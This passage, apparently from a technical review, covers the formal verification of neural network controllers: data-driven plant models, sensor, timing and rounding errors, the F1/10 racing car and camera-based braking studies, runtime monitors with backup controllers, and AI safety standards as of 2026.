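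It is often more useful to ask how much error a certificate tolerates. The interval from −4 to 4 stays invariant as long as 4a − 1 is at most 4, so a can be as large as 1.25. An engineer can compare that limit with measurements.

### Plant models from measured data

Suppose an engineer switches the controller off and measures the two-neuron plant with an error of at most 0.05 in the second reading. If the state goes from 0.5 to a measured 0.62, the coefficient lies between 1.14 and 1.34. If it goes from 2 to a measured 2.42, the coefficient lies between 1.185 and 1.235, and every interval up to about 4.25 is invariant for all plants that fit the data. Starting farther from zero gives tighter bounds but makes the experiment riskier on an unstable plant.

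Hu and colleagues, whose learned Lyapunov functions appeared in the previous section, do this for nonlinear plants. They write the plant as ẋ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of possible terms, such as x₁ or x₁x₃, and the matrix A is unknown. Measured rates of change give an estimate A₀, and a matrix Δ bounds the measurement errors over the whole experiment. The Lyapunov function V then has to satisfy

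2∇V·A₀Z + α·|∇V·Δ|² + (1/α)·|Z₀⁺Z|² < 0

at every state except the target. The first term is twice the rate at which V changes under the estimated model. The other two cover the worst error in that estimate, where Z₀⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix of recorded values of Z. They come from the inequality 2pq ≤ αp² + q²/α, which holds for every positive α, and the training program adjusts α together with the networks. If the condition holds, V falls for every plant consistent with the data.

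The proof still depends on assumptions about the experiment. The list Z may contain unnecessary terms, but if it lacks one that matters, such as a friction term, the proof doesn't cover the real plant. The method also assumes exact readings of the state and the command, and a known bound on the errors in the rate of change.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, put the measurements into the stability test without first computing a model. For a vehicle with four state variables and one command, five samples were enough, and the result matched the one from the known equations. The term "model-free" somewhat overstates the method's independence from a model, because it assumes a linear plant and noise-free data, and under those conditions five suitable samples determine the equations exactly. The analysis also established safety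 for only two control periods. The vehicle started within 0.1 of the lane centre, and by the third period the computed set extended beyond the permitted distance of 2.

A third option is to train a network to act as the plant. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark in which a small ReLU network approximates a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. This makes verification easier because the verifiers no longer have to handle sines and cosines. But a stability proof then covers the substitute network, and it applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

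### Sensor errors and late commands

Small sensor errors are easy to include in the model. If the two-neuron controller reads the deviation with an error of up to 0.1, its command near the target is wrong by up to 0.1. As with an imitation error of that size, the loop stays close to zero but may never settle there. The outer limit of 5 doesn't change, because at large deviations the network commands its maximum regardless of the exact reading.

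*Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) lists both timing uncertainty and imperfect perception as practical limits of autonomous systems. Earlier sections showed that a constant delay, or a change from sampled to continuous feedback, can change the verification result. Irregular delays also matter. For example, the slowest evaluation of the wrench controller's network took longer than the control period.

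Suppose the two-neuron controller sometimes misses its deadline and the motor keeps the old command. From a small deviation x, a timely command brings the state to 0.2x. If the next update is missed, the state goes to 1.2 · 0.2x − x = −0.76x, which is still smaller in magnitude than x. If the one after that is missed too, it goes to −1.91x. The loop still settles if every second update is missed, but not if two out of every three are. A proof that assumes perfect timing does not reveal this limit. An engineer has to include the possible sequences of missed updates in the model, or use a proof like the one for the KeYmaera X car, which covers any interval between decisions up to a maximum T.

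### A racing car in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested whether proofs about a small racing car held up on the car itself. The car comes from the F1/10 competition and steers by lidar, a laser scanner that sends out up to 1,081 rays over 270 degrees and measures the distance to the obstacle each one hits. The controller network takes some of these distances and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle is constant, and the car's top speed is about 2.4 metres per second. The networks tested have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. The team trained them in simulation with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and penalised sharp steering outside the turns, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

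The plant model is a standard one with four state variables: two for position, plus speed and heading. The lidar model is geometry. If a wall is at a distance d and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular to that wall, the reading is

d / cos φ.

This simple formula is hard for a verifier to handle. With a wall 0.75 metres away, turning the car by one degree changes a perpendicular reading by a tenth of a millimetre. The same turn lengthens a ray 80 degrees from the perpendicular from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. In a corner, a ray may also hit any of several walls depending on where the car is, and the verifier has to treat each combination of rays and walls as a separate case.

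Starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway, the car had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one right-angle turn. The team used Verisig, which rewrites the network as differential equations, and cut the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower if the proof failed. With 21 rays, ten of the twelve networks passed, and each piece took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average. The network took only 5% to 20% of that time, and the car and the lidar took the rest. With 41 rays, Verisig completed 98 of the 100 pieces for one network and failed on the other network. With 61 rays, it failed on both networks.

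The team then drove the car with each of the twelve 21-ray networks in a hallway that had the same dimensions as the model. Each network made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. Grouping the published results by the outcome of verification gives this table:

| Outcome of verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
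|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of all runs were safe, and the remaining crashes came from lidar faults that the team could not eliminate. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. This agreement supports the car and lidar models. It is weaker evidence that verification can identify the better networks, since the two networks without a proof did at least as well as the others.

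In the unmodified hallway, only 60% of the runs were safe, and one network with a complete proof crashed in all ten runs. When a laser ray strikes a shiny surface at an angle, it bounces away, and the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The model does not include such readings.

The table suggests that networks that needed finer pieces do worse when rays are missing, but the training algorithm explains the difference at least as well as the size of the pieces does. All six TD3 networks are in the first row, and they account for 50 of that row's 52 safe runs in the unmodified hallway. The DDPG networks on their own don't show the pattern.

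The team could reproduce the fault in simulation once they knew about it. They removed five random rays near the turn and tested four of the networks, which stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the runs. On the real car, the same four had stayed safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The proof could also include such a fault model, but the researchers could not train a network that withstood the missing rays, so they had no robust controller to verify.

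### Controllers that steer by camera

A lidar's readings can be calculated with a formula, but no simple equation gives the thousands of pixel values that a camera produces at a given position and in a given light. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the images and put it into the loop in place of the camera.

Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that is itself trained to tell their images from real ones. A GAN varies its images through a few random numbers with no direct physical meaning, so a proof over a range of these numbers does not cover any clear range of conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the random numbers with physical quantities. The main example is a car that has to brake for a stationary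 obstacle. The image model takes the car's state and the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, and renders a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The team trained the model, which has 28,591 parameters, on frames from CARLA, a driving simulator.

The loop is now a chain of functions that a verifier can bound:

1. The image model turns the distance, the speed and the sun's height into an image.
2. A perception network estimates the distance from the image.
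3. A control network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command, 20 times a second.
4. The plant equations give the next distance and speed.

The proof covers every sun height in the range and lets the height change freely from one image to the next. No real drive varies this much, so the proof is conservative.

The researchers divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell they first simulated thousands of samples in search of a crash. If they found none, they tried to prove that the car always stops in time, by working forwards from the cell and, where that failed, also backwards from the collision. The table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), which used a GAN that produces grey images:

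| Image model | Method | GPU-hours | Cells proved | Cells with a crash | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai, Fan and Bak | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The network could not have prevented most of the crashes. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, which is too little to stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and they estimate that finishing the colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in all.

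The complete result is for the grey GAN, whose images are less faithful than the colour world model's. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the GAN scored 0.449 and the world model scored 0.823 on frames kept out of the world model's training. The proof for the GAN also covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each of the GAN's four random numbers.

For the perception network too, the more accurate design was harder to verify. The benchmark's original design, an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, misjudged the distance by 0.17 metres on average, and the procedure proved only ten cells in ten GPU-hours. A convolutional network with 98,000 parameters was off by 0.38 metres on average, but the procedure proved 120 cells in the same time. The colour results in the table use the convolutional network.

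Akinwande and colleagues make clear that the guarantee holds for the loop with the image model in it, and that no theorem connects that model to a camera. They measured the gap between the image model and the simulator, but not the gap between the simulator and a real road. The proof also doesn't cover rain or a dirty lens, because the colour model varies only the height of the sun. An alternative is to leave out the images and assume that the distance estimate is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. That assumption is easier to test on a road, but the average errors above don't provide such a limit, because the error on a single frame can be far larger than the average.

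### Arithmetic on the device

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a device rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. A calculator that keeps three digits computes 100 + 0.4 − 100 as 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100, but it computes 100 − 100 + 0.4 as 0.4. Manino and colleagues report that such differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs, and that ONNX, a common file format for networks, omits details needed to predict them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier that is sound for a network in exact arithmetic can be unsound for the same network on a device. Replaying counterexamples on the target system, as the CERN team did, exposes such differences only at those inputs.

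Rounding can also change whether a closed-loop property holds. If the two-neuron network rounds its command to the nearest tenth, the command is zero for deviations below 0.05. The plant then pushes the state away from the target until the command becomes nonzero, so the state keeps moving within about 0.06 of the target instead of settling there. A deviation that small would matter in few machines.

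Verifiers could analyse the rounded computation exactly, but this is harder still in the worst case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains why the number format matters. Fixed-point formats keep the point in the same place, so numbers can be added digit by digit with a carry. Floating-point formats let the point move, so the device must line up the digits before adding, which complicates the analysis.

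*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) avoids the exact analysis by treating rounding as a bounded error in the command. It extends VerSAILLE, which checks a network against an envelope of permitted actions, and first checks whether the envelope tolerates errors. In the paper's example, a robot at distance p from a wall may choose any forward speed v with p − T·v ≥ 0, where T is the time until its next decision. This is safe in exact arithmetic, but even a tiny error in v can cause a collision, because a robot that has stopped at the wall may still creep forward. Braking earlier only delays the collision, since the errors can repeat in every period. The envelope becomes robust if the robot may also reverse and always chooses v so that p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

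They describe this as a game in which a "good Demon" picks an action from the envelope and a "bad Angel" picks the worst permitted error. The envelope is robust if the Demon can always keep the system safe. A network is safe if its command in every state is a winning move for the Demon. This is again an input-output property, so existing verifiers can check it, and the guarantee has no time limit.

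For the robot, the proof tolerates errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the speed. Standard 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most 0.0000054, so an engineer can safely give up precision as long as the errors stay within the proof's limits. A program called Daisy, which chooses the number of bits for each variable, produced a version that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 processor cycles instead of 68.

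The same method on larger networks took these times in minutes:

| Network | Proof in exact arithmetic | Proof with bounded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous command | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Cruise control, three possible commands | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collision avoidance, previous advice "do not climb" | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| Collision avoidance, previous advice "do not descend" | 15.8 | 19.1 |

The last two are the aircraft networks that passed the VerSAILLE check in exact arithmetic. The first needed a new envelope, because the old one was safe only if the car could apply its maximum braking exactly. When a network chooses from a short list of commands, any error near the border between two commands can switch the choice, so the proof has to show that both are safe there. Generating the fixed-point code took one and a half to two hours per network. Unlike the robot's, these networks needed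 almost full precision, with 29 to 32 bits for the second cruise controller, so the savings were small.

The tolerance δ has to cover the combined error in the command from all sources. A network that imitates robust MPC uses up part of δ before any rounding. Alsmeier and colleagues keep the imitation error within a prescribed limit by using the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast its output can change between states. The rest of δ has to cover rounding and the motor's imprecision.

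In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues account for finite precision when they construct classical controllers. Some recent work similarly designs neural networks with the machine's arithmetic in mind. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that a device can evaluate as Boolean circuits, without floating-point multiplication. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) keeps the network's internal state away from values too large for the number format.

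In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) study networks that compute their output by solving an equation. These networks are attractive as controllers because a single number, computed from the weights, guarantees that the equation has a solution. Rounding the weights can destroy this guarantee, and the paper gives a simple test for whether it still holds. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the computation diverged with weights of three or four bits and converged with five or more.

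### Does a proof about a model create false confidence?

The F1/10 study gives sceptics a good argument. Ten networks with safety proofs crashed in 36 of 100 runs in the ordinary hallway. A team that saw only the word "verified" might have tested the car less thoroughly than a team with no proof.

Defenders of verification can answer that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers know what to test. This partly worked in the F1/10 study. No car that behaves like the model can crash from the verified starting strip, so each crash of a verified network had to come from a difference between the model and the hallway. When the researchers compared the lidar model with real scans, more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected were within five centimetres of the prediction, so the reflected rays were the most likely cause. Even many simulations with the same lidar model would have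 missed the reflections, and they would not have ruled out the network failing in some untested case.

But this answer works only to the extent that the assumptions can be measured. An experiment can refute the claim that the coefficient is at most 1.25, but not the claim that the image model resembles the camera, because there is no similarity score above which the braking proof carries over. Engineers also have to notice an assumption before they can test it. Driving the car revealed the problem with shiny surfaces, which checking each quantity in the formula d / cos φ would have missed because the formula has no term for them. The sceptics are therefore right that a proof cannot replace tests on the machine, but this is a reason to publish the assumptions and their tests with the proof rather than to abandon the proof.

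Engineers can also keep testing some assumptions while the machine runs. Teuber and colleagues derive their conditions for networks with ModelPlex, a method originally designed to produce monitors that compare a controller's behaviour with the verified envelope. A monitor can check the plant in the same way. Suppose the certificate for the two-neuron loop assumes a coefficient of at most 1.25, but the real value is 1.3. At x = 3 the network commands −1, and the next state should be at most 2.75. The sensor reads 2.9, so the monitor can raise an alarm after one period, while the loop can still recover. At x = 0.1 the same fault changes the next state by only 0.005, too little for most sensors to detect.

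## What engineers learn from the results and how they use them

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues end their cooling tower study by predicting that verification will help control engineers understand how a network behaves as a feedback controller. They did not measure this benefit. They also write that a counterexample helps an engineer understand a system, but the work they cite is about a conventional PLC program. Verification could plausibly help, but that depends on what the engineer wants to understand.

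### Predicting, finding limits and explaining

Understanding a controller can mean being able to predict its command in a given situation, knowing where it stops working, or knowing why it behaves as it does. Engineers need the last of these to repair a fault and to judge whether it will come back in the next version.

For the two-neuron loop we have all three: a formula for the command, the deviation at which the loop stops settling, and the reason, which is the limited strength of the motor. For a network with thousands of weights, engineers have to assemble this knowledge from separate results:

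| Result | Predicts the command? | Finds the limits? | Explains the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of an input-output property | within the proved bounds | only if the condition comes from the plant | no |
| Counterexample | for one input | one failing case | no, but it shows where to look |
| Map of decision boundaries | for the inputs on the map | shows where the command changes | hints at which inputs matter |
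| Reachable sets | show the loop's path for a limited time | within that time | no |
| Certified region | no | yes, though the true region may be larger | sometimes |

When people build a certified region from the physics, engineers can understand why its boundary lies where it does. The motorway invariant, for example, compares braking distances, so an engineer can see why a particular gap is too short. A barrier function that is itself a trained network also defines a boundary, but it doesn't show engineers why the boundary is there.

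None of the six properties in the CERN cooling tower study includes the tower itself, so the study supports its claim only for the network as a decision rule. Understanding the network as a feedback controller requires closed-loop results, such as reachable sets and certified regions.

### Drawing an agent's behaviour

The best example of using verification to study a controller comes from computer networking. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, 2021) examines Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the picture quality of online video. The server stores each short piece of video at six bit rates. A higher rate looks better but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the viewer's buffer of downloaded video runs empty. Pensieve is a feedback controller because each choice changes the buffer and therefore the network's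 next input.

The network has 25 inputs and about 110,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers rewrote it as a mixed-integer program, which gives each neuron an on-off variable, as described in the section on stability. To map the network's decisions, they fixed all the inputs except the amount of video in the buffer and the measured download speed. A solver then listed every on-off pattern of the neurons in which a given bit rate gets the highest score. The network is linear within each pattern, so each pattern gives an area with straight edges, and together these areas form an exact map.

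One map shows the network's choices when the previous bit rate was 300 kilobits per second, and another shows them when it was 750. The network keeps its previous rate in a band between the area where it always chooses 300 and the area where it always chooses 750. A thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C works the same way. Small fluctuations in download speed within the band therefore don't change the picture quality. The maps describe single decisions, but an engineer who knows how the buffer behaves can use them to draw a conclusion about the feedback loop.

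Each map varies only two inputs and holds the others at average values. An engineer could get nearly the same map by running the network on a fine grid of those two inputs, but the exact method also guarantees that no thin strip of different behaviour between the grid points is missed.

A second result would have been hard to get from a grid. Other researchers had noticed in recorded runs that Pensieve hardly ever chose 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues first set up conditions that should favour this rate and proved that even then it never had the highest probability. They then removed as many conditions as they could, and the proof still held with only the four latest speed measurements fixed at 1,200 and every other input free. The paper's introduction states the result for all inputs, which is more than this proof covers. Pensieve chooses at random according to the probabilities,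 so it still picks 1,200 occasionally.

The researchers also tested which inputs matter. In two example situations, they let one group of inputs take any permitted value and checked whether the most likely bit rate could change. False speed measurements could change it in both situations, but false sizes for the next pieces of video could not change it in either, even if the 750-kilobit version appeared to be as large as the 4,300-kilobit one. This is surprising because a larger piece takes longer to download. Engineers can now investigate why training produced a network that ignores the sizes in these situations, which the test does not explain.

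### Limits of what the answers teach

Verification gives engineers answers only to the questions they ask, but a broad question can reveal problems they did not anticipate. Nobody would have thought to write a property about the jump in the intruder's angle that probably misled the ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran found it by asking whether the aircraft can collide at all. Looking for the weakest conditions under which a result holds, as in the Pensieve study, also reveals facts that nobody suspected. This limitation is therefore most serious when engineers check only a short list of narrow input-output properties, which is what most would write first.

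A counterexample shows where a controller fails but not why. A list of failing inputs for the first motorway network, however long, would not reveal that its training data rarely included leading cars braking hard. To find a cause, engineers can change one input at a time until the failure disappears, form a theory, and then use a verifier to check it over a whole range of inputs. The theory has to come from a person who knows the plant and the training data.

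Engineers learn even less from an "unknown" verdict, but it can lead them to a narrower question that the solver can answer. In one Pensieve situation, the solver ran for an hour without determining whether false delay measurements could change the decision. When the researchers let only the four latest delay measurements vary, it proved within eight seconds that the decision would not change. The engineer still doesn't know whether false values in older measurements could change it.

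For the cooling tower, engineers learned at least as much from exhaustive testing as from verification, because the test results are enough to draw complete maps of the network's decisions at the resolution of the sensors. But Pensieve has 25 inputs. Even if each could take only ten values, testing all 10²⁵ combinations at the speed of the CERN tests would take more than 300 trillion years.

Nobody appears to have measured whether verification results help engineers understand a neural network controller. The closest evidence comes from the engineering company Bosch and concerns conventional systems. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed automotive engineers, who found formal notation and verification results hard to interpret. In a second part, engineers answered questions before and after seeing a method that explains counterexamples,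 and they were more comfortable with the explained results. This part had no comparison group, and engineers can feel more comfortable with results without understanding them better. The survey does suggest that counterexamples without explanations help fewer people than their advocates assume.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Two groups of engineers could study the same controller for the same amount of time, both using simulations but only one also using verification results. Both groups would then predict the controller's commands for new inputs and mark where they expect the feedback loop to fail.

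### From a requirement to a formal property

In their 2025 review of methods for CERN, Fink and colleagues treat writing the question as a job for several people. They distinguish functional requirements, such as "the temperature should stabilize around 30 °C", from safety requirements, such as "the temperature must never go above 60 °C". Control engineers think about both in terms of convergence and stability, while formal methods experts use logic, and misunderstandings between them are common. The review recommends this procedure, which it takes from recent standards on AI safety:

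1. A functional safety engineer analyses the risks with other experts and writes a high-level safety requirement.
2. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, such as limits on a temperature.
3. A formal methods expert translates the specification into equations or logical formulas that a tool accepts.

The team then chooses a method and runs the check. If the system passes, it goes into service under monitoring. If it fails, the team revises the system or the specification and tries again, often several times.

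The 60 °C limit is easy to translate into a formula stating that the temperature is at most 60 at all times. "Around 30 °C" becomes a property only once someone decides how close is close enough, how soon the water must get there, and from which starting temperatures. The result might be "from any start between 20 and 40 °C, the temperature is within half a degree of 30 after ten minutes and stays there". The team learns something about the plant's purpose by writing this sentence, before running any tool. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), who describe a verification service for PLC programs, likewise credit formal methods with making requirements less ambiguous and exposing errors early.

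Each translation in this procedure can also change a requirement's meaning, as the printed cooling tower assertions show, and the control engineer may be unable to read the final formula. According to Fink and Fernández Adiego, CERN has connected its PLCverif tool to FRET, a NASA program in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning. Similarly, the tool from Dethise and colleagues offers network operators a few building blocks, such as "this input lies in this range" and "this output is the largest", and generates the mathematics automatically.

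The review also compares methods. In its table, reproduced here in words, "partly" means that a method can prove some true properties but not all:

| Method | Proves properties? | Finds violations? | Scalability | Handles feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation through the network | partly | yes | good | no |
| Optimisation, including SMT | yes | yes | poor | no |
| Search for counterexamples | no | yes | very good | no |
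| Reachable sets over k periods | partly | yes | medium | for limited time |
| Lyapunov and barrier functions | partly | yes | medium | yes |
| Model checking | yes | yes | very poor | yes |

One entry needs a qualification. A failed Lyapunov or barrier check is not yet a violation, because it refutes only the proposed function.

The last row shows a change of emphasis at CERN. In 2023, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues advised engineers to use PLCverif, which relies on model checking, as long as it was fast enough. Two years later, Fink and colleagues wrote that model checking is unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs. The two statements are compatible because the cooling tower network is small. A team with a larger controller should start with a method other than model checking.

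### After a failed check

When a verifier finds a real fault, engineers can add the counterexample to the training data and retrain the network, but they should first check whether any controller could pass. In the two-neuron loop, for example, retraining cannot help at x = 6 because the motor is too weak there. The engineer has to fit a stronger motor or exclude that state from the operating range.

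Even when a better network exists, retraining may not find it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call the repair of networks an open research topic with no clear method. A counterexample is a single point, and new weights that correct the command there can make it wrong elsewhere, so engineers have to run every check again. For example, making emergency stops common in the motorway car's training reduced the number of regions with counterexamples by only about a quarter.

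CERN has tried retraining the network that helps operators align crystal collimators. The network takes signals from two radiation monitors while a crystal turns, and recognises when the crystal deflects stray particles correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) searched for small, physically plausible disturbances to the signals that change the network's output, then trained it further on them. This raised accuracy on disturbed signals by up to 18.6% without lowering it on clean ones.

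The search can miss disturbances, so the improvement is not a proof. Formal verifiers were hard to apply because the software first rescales each stretch of signal by its own mean and standard deviation, and each tool needs special bounds for that step. The researchers also found errors that persisted over several neighbouring stretches, which matter more than isolated errors because operators look for trends. This network assists a person, but the same concern applies to closed-loop controllers, because a plant can often absorb one wrong command more easily than ten in a row.

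Narrowing the operating range, as Bak and Tran did in their proof for fast aircraft, is often quicker than retraining the network. The restriction is useful only if something keeps the machine within that range. The two-neuron loop needs no extra safeguard because its range from −4 to 4 is invariant, meaning that if the loop starts there, it stays there. In other cases, engineers need a device that detects when the machine is about to leave the range and a second controller that can take over.

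### A monitor and a backup controller

A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. Here, the monitor tests whether each command from the network is safe before the system executes it. If the command is unsafe, a simple backup controller supplies a different one.

The plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) is enough to show how this works. Suppose a huge, unverified network proposes the commands, and the backup is the rule "−x, limited to the range from −1 to 1". The monitor accepts a command u only if

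−4 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 4.

At x = 3.5, a proposal of −0.5 would bring the state to 3.7, so the monitor accepts it. A proposal of 0 would bring the state to 4.2, so the monitor rejects it, and the backup's command of −1 brings the state to 3.2 instead. The backup can keep every state between −4 and 4 within that range, so a loop that starts there never leaves it, whatever the network proposes.

A strong argument for monitoring the network instead of verifying it is that the proof covers the plant, the monitor and the backup, and does not depend on the network's weights. The proof therefore applies to networks far too large for any verifier and remains valid when engineers retrain them. The monitor and the backup can also be conventional programs, for which safety engineers have established methods.

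The engineer still needs a plant model and an invariant set, which are the hardest parts of many closed-loop proofs. The monitor also has to check the proposed command, not only the current state, because it may act too late if it waits for the state to cross a limit. For example, the backup could still recover at x = 4.4, but a single wrong command of 1 would take the state to 6.28, from which no controller can recover.

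Bad measurements can cause errors in the monitor as well as the network. In the hallway where the racing car crashed, a monitor that relied on the same lidar would also have detected open space where there was a shiny wall. Some machines also lack a simple backup. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its backup needs a manoeuvre that engineers have separately proved safe.

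A monitor also does not make the network useful. The monitor above would accept every command from the controller u = −0.2x, which never reduces a deviation. If the monitor rejects commands often, the machine mostly runs on its backup and loses the network's advantage.

Verification and monitoring work better together than either does alone. If a team proves that the network's commands always pass the monitor's test within a region, the monitor should never intervene there. Any intervention then points to something the proof didn't cover, such as a changed plant, a sensor fault or a software error. Without the proof, an ordinary mistake by the network could also explain the intervention.

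Practical experience so far is mostly with detecting faults. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris, for which researchers formalised 20 requirements. Monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, and also showed that some requirements which appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. The same report describes an underwater vehicle whose developers combined checks of its neural networks, checks of the closed loop and runtime monitoring. In industry, Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) presents a safety architecture, developed for Hitachi, for using AI-based controllers in industrial robots.

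### What standards and regulators accept in late 2026

Process plants such as CERN's cooling systems follow IEC 61511, a standard for safety instrumented systems, which are separate sets of sensors, logic and actuators that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The standard recommends formal methods for conventional programs, but as of September 2025 it did not cover neural networks for these systems, according to Fink and colleagues. A network could still run the ordinary control loop if a conventional safety system can override it, with the safety system serving as the monitor and backup.

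Newer documents address AI directly, but most of them give guidance rather than requirements:

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | functional safety in general | technical report, January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | its successor, with requirements | in development; Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | published December 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | aviation in the EU | proposal, November 2025 |

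ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report in the first row, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Its successor is meant to turn this material into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for Part 1, also covers both uses. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

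ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep networks. Fink and colleagues report that both this document and the ISO/IEC technical report recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. This recommendation gives engineers a reason to include a proof in their safety case but does not make the proof sufficient.

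Using a network for the safety function itself remains hard to justify. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) gives the view of one practitioner, the head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. Kindermann expects that anyone defending such a choice today would have to explain why they took the risk, but adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI.

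European aviation's AI rules are still proposals. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026, the agency also published a proposed third issue of its AI guidance.

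A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities shows what evidence regulators are likely to request. Applicants should describe the system's intended function and operating limits. They should also explain how they chose the training data, how they verified the model's performance and robustness, and how they will detect problems in service. A formal proof would help with verification, and a certified region could support the stated operating limits. Neither would provide evidence about data, human oversight or monitoring.

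The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles and plans but contains no requirements that a manufacturer could use to certify a neural network controller. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also worked on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning.
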